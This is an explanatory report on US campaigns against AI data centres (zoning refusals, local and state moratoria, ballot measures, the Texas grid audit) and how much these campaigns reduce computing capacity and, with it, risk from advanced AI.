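# Can political campaigns against data centres reduce the risks of advanced AI?

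## Data centres, AI risk and the campaigns

Data centres are buildings that house the computers used to run artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies are building more and larger ones every year, and residents, environmental groups and politicians have organised to stop them, especially in the United States. Many researchers have a different worry, that AI systems will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, either because malicious people use them or because nobody can control them. Making AI more capable takes computing power, which requires data centres, so a campaign that blocks one might also slow the arrival of dangerous systems, even if the campaigners didn't intend this.

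### What a data centre does

A data centre is a building or campus of computers with its power supply and cooling. Engineers measure its size by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 MW, while large AI centres can exceed 100 MW. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the campus in Abilene, Texas, of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will need about as much electricity as Seattle, cover more than 450 football pitches and cost $32 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI also tracks 99 AI sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

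Much of what neighbours notice about an AI data centre results from how densely its machines are packed. A single cabinet, a little over two metres tall, can hold 72 AI chips and draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid coolant over the chips and release the heat outdoors. Some designs do this by evaporating water, while others use air-cooled chillers that reuse much more of the water. Distance from users hardly matters because, as Epoch AI points out, a chatbot takes far longer to compose an answer than the signal takes to cross the globe. Developers can therefore build wherever they can get power.

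The computers do two kinds of work, training and inference. *Training* creates or improves a model, the program at the core of an AI system. The chips run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust it when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to write. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent one takes about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. *Inference* is running a finished model for its users, as when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip. *Compute* is the computing power available for both.

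Developers want more compute for several reasons. Over the past decade, AI improved largely because companies made training runs bigger, and the compute used to train frontier models still grows about fivefold a year. Research takes more compute than the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final training of models it released. The rest went to other work such as experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Inference compute grows with the number of users and the work behind each answer, since newer "reasoning" models go through intermediate steps before they reply.

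Outsiders often cannot tell what a given data centre is used for, or by whom. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share may have risen since. A town that turns away an AI data centre may have turned away a frontier training site, a place for answering chatbot questions, or capacity that a different kind of firm would have rented.

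### Capability-driven risk and other harms

*Capability-driven risk* is risk that grows with what AI systems can do. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as acting on their own.

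Another risk is catastrophic misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models over their cybersecurity capabilities. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI and has long rebutted claims about its environmental toll, mentions the order in an essay on the data-centre backlash. He also lists the risk of extreme concentration of power, in which AI lets a few people set up a totalitarian government that nobody can remove.

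The local harms of data centres include higher electricity bills, water use, noise, exhaust fumes and the loss of farmland or a view. The evidence for them is uneven. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide spiked near a data centre in Memphis after Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines there. A market monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states to the data-centre building boom, but some industry observers blame faulty forecasts by the grid operator instead. Water use is among the most common complaints but the weakest nationally, because American farms use about 2,000 times as much water as data centres use directly. A single site can still strain a dry district. All these harms come from the building and do not depend on how capable the models inside are. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* notes that data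 centres for ordinary business computing share the features that people object to.

A halt to new data centre construction would not change most of the harms that AI products already cause, because these come from existing models running in existing data centres. Criminals use AI for scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent, a small share of people who use "companion" apps grow lonelier, and translators and illustrators are losing freelance work.

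Some harms fit more than one category. Job losses among translators could become part of a much larger problem if models learn to do most office work, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening and becoming more dangerous. A rough test is whether the harm would get worse if models became more capable and nothing else changed. Scams would get somewhat worse, the risk of losing control of AI would rise drastically, and the hum of a cooling plant would stay the same.

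### Who campaigns, and why

Most campaigns start with residents. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which usually draws about three, to oppose a data centre reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which already has 233 data centres, the organisers a reporter met for The Nation's *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* were mostly in their fifties and sixties. They had joined to protect their homes, and some refused to criticise AI at all.

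Environmental organisations provide much of the campaigns' national and international structure. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a joint letter asking Congress for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centres. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that with climate policy stalled, the climate movement is finding new energy in local fights against data centres. Waging Nonviolence (2026), an outlet for activists, reports that the Climate Emergency Fund, a grant-maker, has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups that organise around data centres and AI. A Spanish organiser told NPR about joint protests in 15 European countries over two days (*How the movement against data centers has gone global*, 2026).

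Politicians on the left and the right have taken up the cause as a fight between ordinary people and a few very rich companies. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a federal moratorium. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and a close ally of President Trump, ran advertisements attacking a Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI hub.

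Few campaigners are motivated by the risks of AI's growing capabilities. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Around the same time the Dutch engineer Joep Meindertsma started the online group that became PauseAI, which has chapters in 15 countries according to the Indian science magazine Shaastra. These groups mostly target AI developers rather than construction sites. In March 2026 about 200 people rallied in San Francisco under the name "Stop the AI Race", partly outside Anthropic's headquarters, in the largest protest of its kind in American history. A month earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), more than 300 people had packed a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, over one small data centre.

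Unease about AI is part of the larger movement against data centres. Residents of Holyoke, Massachusetts, won a citywide ban even though the data centre proposed there was so small that, in theory, it would have had no major effect on power prices or the environment. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026) quotes a speaker at a council meeting who said that such a building "powers the things in society that are breaking us apart". Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centres as a proxy for anxiety about AI in general.

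But that anxiety is mostly about jobs and the conduct of technology companies. Masley observes that when pollsters let opponents of data centres explain their views in their own words, very few mention anything like the dangers of advanced AI. In the passage of the letter to Congress that Food & Water Watch published, the signers list energy, pollution, water and prices, then lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, but not loss of control over AI.

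The lists are most similar on concentration of power. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both warn that a handful of technology companies hold too much power. They are describing the companies today, whereas the capability-driven version of this concern is about what much stronger AI could let its owners do in the future.

Any reduction in capability-driven risk would therefore be largely a side effect. It could still be large, and the campaigners' motives don't determine whether it is real, but they do affect it in two ways. First, residents fight projects near their homes, while frontier training takes place, by Masley's estimate, on perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from angry neighbours. Masley knew of no blocked project among them. Second, a developer can often meet a local complaint without giving up much compute, by paying for grid upgrades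 or changing the cooling. In Uruguay, Google overcame public hostility over drinking water by shrinking its project and dropping water cooling, and then went ahead.

### Two routes to lower risk

The direct route is a chain. A campaign stops a project, the stopped project leaves the world with less compute, less compute slows progress at the frontier, and slower progress lowers the risk. People in the industry fear the first part of it themselves. In August 2026 Axios reported near panic among AI chief executives and Republicans over a sequence in which voters revolt, politicians restrict building, and companies run short of the computing power they need to improve their models. (Executives who want help from politicians have reason to sound alarmed, and Masley notes that the companies spend little of their revenue on countering the backlash.)

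Each link can break in its own way:

1. *From campaign to stopped project.* Campaigners may lose, or may win conditions and a delay instead of a cancellation.
2. *From stopped project to less compute.* The developer may build elsewhere. After one withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it turned to a similar project a hundred miles north, as Understanding AI recounts. If chips are scarcer than sites, losing a site may also cost nothing, because the chips go into another building.
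3. *From less compute to slower frontier progress.* The shortage may fall on inference, making chatbots slower and dearer while training carries on, or on firms that train no frontier models at all.
4. *From slower progress to lower risk.* Extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer or to govern it better. If the lead passes to a less careful company or country, the risk could go up.

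The four links multiply, so the direct effect is zero if any one of them is zero, and the last link can make it negative. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose campaigners stop 1,000 MW, developers rebuild 800 MW of it elsewhere, and frontier developers would have used half of the remaining 200 MW. Frontier developers then lose 100 MW, about half a percent of the capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Masley doubts that local or even state-level bans slow AI much, but makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips, or access to them, to other countries), because together they would close off the easiest ways around a ban.

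Opposition to data centres may reduce AI risk indirectly by leading to laws on AI itself, such as compulsory safety testing before a model's release. The federal bill would ban data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) makes the same case from the socialist left, treating a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI rather than as the goal.

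This route can work even where the direct one fails. A moratorium that deprives frontier AI developers of only a few megawatts may still frighten legislators, or give AI companies a reason to bargain. Its main weakness is that politicians can satisfy the public without regulating AI models. In July 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. This addresses the complaint about electricity bills but does nothing about loss of control. Masley fears that a politician who backs a moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI, making a later bill on frontier models look unnecessary. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) welcome the local debates but worry that attention to the buildings hides the growing power of the companies that use them.

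## How campaigns stop or delay data centres

Before a data centre can open, its developer needs zoning approval, usually some environmental permits, and a grid connection unless the site generates its own power. Campaigns succeed by persuading whoever controls one of these to refuse or delay it, and they mostly succeed early. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), a note from a firm that advises data-centre operators, reports that most cancellations happen while developers are buying land and seeking planning consent. In the cases it describes from early 2026, nobody had yet spent money on physical infrastructure.

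### Zoning refusals

American towns and counties decide what people may build where. If the rules for a plot do not already allow a data centre, the developer asks for rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission usually gives advice, and an elected council or county board votes. A refusal stops one project on one site and does not expire, but the developer can often revise the plan and apply again, or go elsewhere. In early 2026 the council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a $1.5 billion campus for the second time, although its planning commission had recommended approval. Many disputes never reach a vote. The developer Cloverleaf dropped its plans in Greenleaf, Wisconsin, after residents and officials opposed them, and another developer, QTS, dropped a project elsewhere in the state a few weeks later.

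Officials can refuse a data centre only where they have discretion. Some zoning codes allow data centres "by right", so any project that meets the written standards goes ahead without a vote. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) notes that Loudoun County, Virginia, ended this, and every new proposal there now needs officials' approval. Voters can also replace the officials. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million project the next month.

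A local vote against a data centre does not always stop it. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began within weeks of a local vote against it. The site is now Stargate Michigan, which the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, dates the first foundations and steel to May 2026, a second building to June and a third, of 461 MW, to October. The campaigners' failure in Saline probably matters more for AI risk than a dozen successful refusals of smaller projects, because OpenAI trains frontier models.

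### Local moratoria and lawsuits

When a council or county board adopts a moratorium, officials stop accepting or approving data centre applications across the whole town or county. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina did this between February and the summer of 2026, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. Their pauses last from several months to a year and cover rezoning requests, special-use permits and site plans. Lengths vary more elsewhere, from 45 days in Monterey Park, California, to 180 days in Aurora, Illinois, and a year in New Orleans. A few moratoria restrict services that data centres need instead of planning applications. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a utility authority that suspended new water and sewer connections for data centres at the request of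 the towns that run it.

Local moratoria have spread quickly. In early 2026, more than 60 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or restrictive ordinance, according to Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

Councils choose temporary halts partly for legal reasons. Legal 500 warns that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, because a town generally cannot exclude a lawful use of land. A pause is easier to defend if the council spends it writing rules on noise, water or power. Monterey Park and New Orleans adopted their pauses while they considered permanent bans, but a council can also let the pause lapse and approve projects under stricter conditions. In that case, the moratorium delays the developer by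 some months and perhaps requires a more expensive cooling system.

Residents can sue to overturn a data centre's approval, and developers can ask a judge to strike down a moratorium. Developers can argue that state law never gave the council this power, that the council failed to give proper notice, or that it used a resolution to suspend an ordinance, which many courts do not allow. There are few precedents so far. The threat of damages can end a moratorium without a ruling. In May 2026 Hill County adopted the first data-centre moratorium in Texas. A developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the measure a month later, according to the Texas Tribune. Nearby Hood County had rejected two proposed moratoria in February, after a state senator warned the commissioners that they lacked the legal authority. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt a moratorium.

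Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that several jurisdictions, not only Hill County, have rescinded or replaced their moratoria in response to lawsuits. A county with a small budget is in a weak position against a developer planning to spend billions. A list that records when moratoria were adopted but not whether they were later rescinded will overstate how many are in force.

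### Ballot measures

In some places residents can bypass their officials by voting on data centre measures directly. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, the largest group so far, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Over the whole year, voters backed limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided, according to a count by the election tracker Ballotpedia cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

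These 40 results differ greatly in force. About half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities, including Urbana and Piqua, and bans on data centres using more than 25 MW in four others. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on specific plots. Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Other communities adopted pauses of around 180 days or gave residents a vote on large projects. Some of the Illinois measures were non-binding advisory questions.

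The 25 MW limit is the most interesting for AI risk because it blocks large AI campuses but allows most ordinary business computing, since it sits at the top of the range that the IEA gives for a traditional data centre. Critics say such thresholds are hard to measure and rest on outdated figures for the average facility. But unlike a general ban on data centres, a power limit at least separates frontier training sites from local server buildings.

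Measures that amend a city's charter can last longer than ordinary council decisions because a new council cannot repeal them on its own. But they mostly apply to future projects. State law often protects developers who already have final approval, a principle called vested rights. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those that have permits or are already being built will largely proceed, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Outright bans may also be challenged for excluding a lawful use of land.

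The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would extend the 25 MW limit to the whole state. It hopes to put the amendment on the ballot in 2027. A statewide limit would stop developers from getting around a local limit by building in another town in Ohio.

### State orders

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to withhold discretionary permits for building or expanding large data centres, with a threshold of 50 MW (Kosek and Lee, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026). The pause ends when another department completes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no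 fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

Data centres mainly used for manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt. The moratorium covers pending applications unless the department had already accepted them as complete, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). State legislators passed a bill in June that went further, with a one-year moratorium starting at 20 MW, new electricity and water rates for data centres, and mandatory public hearings. Hochul's staff told Axios that an order was faster and that the bill raised questions that needed more negotiation (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*).

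New York is a small market for data centres. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) cites Cleanview's count of nine large facilities there with a combined 205 MW, less than half the capacity of the third building at Saline. Developers had plans for another 9,797 MW in the state, about a tenth of what they had planned in Texas. Some of these plans were already delayed. In Tonawanda, near Buffalo, a 300 MW project was on hold in early June because of a backlog at the grid operator, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre. If the backlog lasts longer than the moratorium, the moratorium will not have delayed that project.

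Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of more than 20 MW, to run until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. Mills supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development under way at a former paper mill in Jay.

As in Jay, governors are under the most pressure to exempt projects that already have money, jobs and a town council's support. These projects are also the most likely to be completed. A moratorium that exempts them therefore mainly stops early-stage projects, many of which would have failed anyway.

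Most other states have only proposed moratoriums. In June the Rockefeller Institute listed moratorium bills in 14 states, with thresholds from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma and several other states. Only the bills in Maine and New York had passed a legislature. In September Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) judged that few if any of the pending bills could become law in the short term. Governors can act faster than legislatures. In the autumn Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, also wants a moratorium, though the state has almost no data centres to stop.

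Cleanview counted nine states that, after the November elections, had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 41% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. If the governors keep their promises, state orders will matter far more than all the local measures so far, although most of the pledges apply to projects that have not started construction.

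### The Texas grid audit

Texas used grid connections to control data centres. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and large data centres must join a queue to connect to it. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres. The requests totalled over 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

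On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre in the queue before approving any more. ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of how much electricity each large power user can receive. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits.

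The permit halt ended in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. According to the same source, a story widely shared after the permit halt ended was only half right in claiming that Texas had lifted its freeze on 1,800 projects. ERCOT must give the commission two reports by 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

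The delay this adds depends on how far along a project was. It may be small for projects awaiting the grid study. ERCOT had already planned to check whether each Batch Zero project was ready to build, for example by asking for a lease and permits. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) explains that ERCOT had meant to do this during the study but must now finish it first. The extra wait is roughly the length of the check, which is a matter of months. A finished data centre waiting for permission to switch on loses more, because its chips sit idle. By late November, the pause on these permissions had lasted almost four months.

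Developers also had ways around the audit. It does not stop projects that generate their own power on site, or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, where several large data centres are in development. Construction continued while both pauses were in force. In October, the developer Crusoe started a 450 MW building for Microsoft in Abilene, according to Cleanview's satellite data. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner and a supporter of stricter laws, dismissed Abbott's directive as talk without action.

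The audit could still have a lasting effect if ERCOT turns projects away. In September it provisionally left 373 projects, with 302 GW of requested demand, out of Batch Zero, the first group. But this does not cancel them, and many were never likely to be built. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the utility commission, said in June that much of the demand in the queue would not come to Texas.

### How many projects have campaigners stopped?

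Two trackers supply most of the national figures. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a firm that does research for AI companies. Heatmap Pro is the data service of Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate. Data Center Watch's totals cover projects that opposition has "blocked or delayed", while Heatmap Pro's headline figures cover only cancellations.

| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: cancelled |
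|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 48 projects, $156 billion | at least 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 projects, about $130 billion | at least 20 projects, about 3.5 GW |
| January to September 2026 | | at least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |

For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists almost four times as many projects as Heatmap Pro. Much of the gap comes from delays. If a town adopts a six-month moratorium while a developer is planning a $2 billion data centre there, the whole $2 billion goes into the "blocked or delayed" total, even if the developer breaks ground six months later and spends the full amount. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered about two years up to early 2025, only $18 billion of the $64 billion total was for blocked projects, and the other $46 billion was for delayed ones.

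Exponent found further problems in that report. The report did not attribute every cancellation or suspension to local groups, and permitting or a change in regulation had caused many of the delays. Several large projects listed as blocked or cancelled had met no local opposition, and the developer had simply withdrawn a proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Counting these as blocked makes the campaigns look stronger than they are. Exponent was writing about the first report, and Data Center Watch may have tightened its method since, but it still uses the category "blocked or delayed".

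Cancellations are a better measure, and they have risen fast. Heatmap Pro counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of that year. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that developers cancelled more investment between July and September 2026 than in all of 2025. This is probably an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and the total leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoria.

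But a cancelled project may have been unlikely to go ahead anyway. Developers often propose more sites than they can use, or seek land and power before they have a customer. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy had proposed a gas power plant that would sell electricity to a data centre next door. It did not intend to build or run the data centre itself, and still spoke only of a potential customer. Nearly 77% of voters approved a ban, which removed a possible site, but it is hard to say that this reduced computing capacity.

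Heatmap Pro's best-known finding is that about 40% of data centres facing sustained local opposition are eventually cancelled. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports this figure alongside an estimate by Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, who expects only about 10% of the projects under way to be completed. If Freed is even roughly right, most projects that nobody opposes will fail as well. Measuring the effect of opposition would require comparing contested projects with similar uncontested ones, which the 40% figure does not do. By October 2026, Heatmap's estimate had risen to about half of the projects that met local backlash that year, but it also lacked this comparison.

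Shortages of power and equipment account for some of the failures. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 data centres, with 16 GW of demand, due for completion that year. It expected 30–50% of them to be late and named power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition as causes (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the year's capacity showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. When a developer without a grid connection withdraws after a heated public meeting, a tracker may credit the opponents even if the missing connection was the reason, and the developer may not dispute it.

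Individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals. When a council votes down a project that its own planners had recommended, or a new board cancels a project weeks after a recall, opposition very probably caused the decision. Enough such cases now exist to be confident that campaigns stop some real projects. The steep rise in cancellations since 2023 is also evidence, even though developers are proposing many more data centres than before.

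The dollar figures are much less reliable as a measure of lost capacity. The $260 billion in cancellations is what developers said they would invest over the lifetime of their projects, often many years, and for much of it they had neither raised the money nor found customers. It equals about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres and AI, but that fraction overstates how much of the boom campaigners have stopped. In May, Fortune estimated that blocked projects came to between 8 and 20% of one year's capital spending. The top of that range is roughly Data Center Watch's entire 2025 total, including delayed projects, divided by the $785 billion that the rating agency Moody's expected six large companies to spend in 2026.

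## What happens to total computing capacity in the United States

When a council turns away a data centre, the company that wanted the computing power still wants it. The developer can look for land in the next county, or the customer can rent from another developer whose project met no opposition. Operators can also convert older buildings to liquid cooling and fill them with AI chips, which CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026), a report from the world's largest commercial property firm, describes as increasingly popular. The country therefore loses less capacity than opponents stop:

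*net loss = planned capacity stopped × (1 − share rebuilt elsewhere)*

The formula does not account for delays. A replacement that opens two years late counts as no loss, even though the computing power is missing for those two years.

Even the net figure matters only where sites or power are the *binding constraint*, the input in shortest supply. A data centre needs an approved site, electricity and chips, and a company can run only as much capacity as the scarcest of them allows. Suppose a company has chips for 1,000 MW and approved, powered sites for 1,200 MW. If it loses a 100 MW site, it loses no computing capacity, because its remaining sites can still hold all its chips. If it instead has chips for 1,200 MW and sites for 1,000 MW, it loses 100 MW of capacity until it finds another site.

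### A worked example

Developers cancelled at least 4.7 GW of data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to a Heatmap Pro count reported by Gizmodo. Most of these projects would have opened in the later 2020s, so the fairest comparison is with the capacity that developers will add then. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research firm Rystad Energy, forecasts 121 GW of new American capacity from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 GW a year.

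Cancellations have since sped up. Heatmap Pro counted about 3.5 GW in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about 14 GW a year. Nobody has measured the share of cancelled capacity that developers rebuild elsewhere, so the table uses low, middle and high values.

| Share rebuilt elsewhere | Net loss at the 2025 rate (4.7 GW stopped) | Net loss at the early 2026 rate (14 GW stopped) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 GW, or 12% of a year's additions | 11.2 GW, or 37% |
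| 50% | 2.4 GW, or 8% | 7 GW, or 23% |
| 80% | 0.9 GW, or 3% | 2.8 GW, or 9% |

These estimated losses are too high, because they assume that every cancelled project would otherwise have been built. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad Energy expects only about 40% of it to be built in that time. If the cancelled projects had the same chance of being built, the loss in the middle row falls to about 3% of a year's additions at the 2025 rate and 9% at the early 2026 rate. The loss may be smaller still, because opponents mostly stop projects at an early stage, when they are least likely to be built.

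The figures for cancellations and yearly additions are also rough. For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro put cancellations at about $130 billion, while Relae, another tracker, counted 16 stopped projects worth $64 billion, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). *Data Centres*, a forecast by the property consultancy Knight Frank, implies that North America will add only 12.6 GW in 2027, compared with Rystad Energy's 30 GW. Some of the difference arises because Knight Frank counts the power used by the computers but not by the cooling. Using 12.6 GW, the middle loss at the 2025 rate, after the discount for projects that would have failed anyway, would be 8% instead of 3%.

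### Three projects after defeat

The share rebuilt affects the result more than anything else in the formula, and the evidence for it consists mostly of individual cases. In the best-known case, a developer left Matthews, North Carolina, for Stokes County. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's account disputed that the project had simply moved, pointing out that the Matthews plan covered 120 acres, while the Stokes County plan covers 1,800 acres next to a coal power plant. The whole Matthews project was lost if the developer wanted both sites all along, but if it wanted only one, the opponents in Matthews helped bring about a plan that covers fifteen times as much land.

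The move from Memphis, Tennessee, to Southaven, Mississippi, matters more for AI risk because the company involved, xAI, trains frontier models. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the move in arguing for a national halt, because after resistance in Memphis the project went across the state line, where it affects the same people's air and water. But xAI was already running a data centre in Memphis, and was growing so fast that it might have built the new $20 billion one in Southaven even without the resistance. Either way, the resistance seems unlikely to have reduced xAI's capacity much.

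Opponents of data centres in Aurora, Colorado, won twice on the evening of 23 November 2026. The mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned Trident, a 500 MW project that would have been the largest announced data centre in the state. The council then voted unanimously for a moratorium that could last until the end of September 2027. Days later, residents learned that Microsoft had applied to build another data centre in the city just hours before the moratorium took effect. The moratorium also leaves undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres. One resident complained to OutFront Magazine (2026) about having to fight "city by city, plot of land by plot of land".

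Microsoft's building would be about 385,000 square feet, a quarter the size of Trident. If Microsoft packed its computers as densely as Vantage had planned to, the building would use roughly 130 MW, leaving Aurora with about 370 MW less than Vantage had proposed. Whether the country also loses that capacity depends on where Vantage and its customers go next, and on whether Microsoft would have applied even if Trident had gone ahead.

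Cases like these cannot show what share is rebuilt on average. A local reporter will notice a developer that reappears in the next county, but probably not one that builds three states away a year later. Replacement is even harder to see when the customer signs a lease with a different company, because no document connects the lease to the cancelled project. These gaps hide relocation, but other errors exaggerate it. A company with dozens of projects will nearly always have a newer one that looks like a replacement, and cases in which a developer gives up and nobody takes its place make poor news stories.

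### Construction since the backlash

Totals avoid these problems because they include every replacement, whoever builds it. Data-centre capacity under construction in CBRE's eight main North American markets rose 24.8% in the first half of 2026, to a record 7,481 MW. Only 1.4% of finished space was vacant, and tenants had already leased 80.4% of the space under construction.

CBRE's markets account for only a small part of national capacity. Cleanview, whose satellite images cover the country, counted 58 GW of data centres under construction in November, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Developers had started building 38 GW in twelve months, twice as much as in the twelve months before. Campaigns have not stopped growth, even though cancellations multiplied over the same period. But these totals can't show whether capacity would have grown faster without the campaigns.

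Data centre vacancy is low because companies fill new buildings as soon as they open, so a customer who loses a planned building has almost nowhere to go. If 10% of space were empty, the customer could move into an existing building within weeks. In Northern Virginia, the largest market, vacancy is 0.2%, and the customer must wait for somebody to build. Low vacancy therefore makes a net loss of capacity more likely in the short run. Over several years it makes a net loss less likely, because rising rents attract developers to other places. Asking rents rose for every size of lease in the first half of 2026, by as much as 8.3%.

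Developers are already building in those other places. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a report for the property firm JLL, finds that markets outside the established centres hold 77% of the North American construction pipeline. *CBRE* (Data Center Frontier, 2026), a trade journal's account of the same CBRE report, describes campuses of a gigawatt or more in South Georgia, where developers went partly because officials were less likely to refuse them. Land and power also draw developers to the countryside, so opposition explains only some of the shift. But counts of cancelled or relocated projects leave out those whose developers avoided hostile towns from the start.

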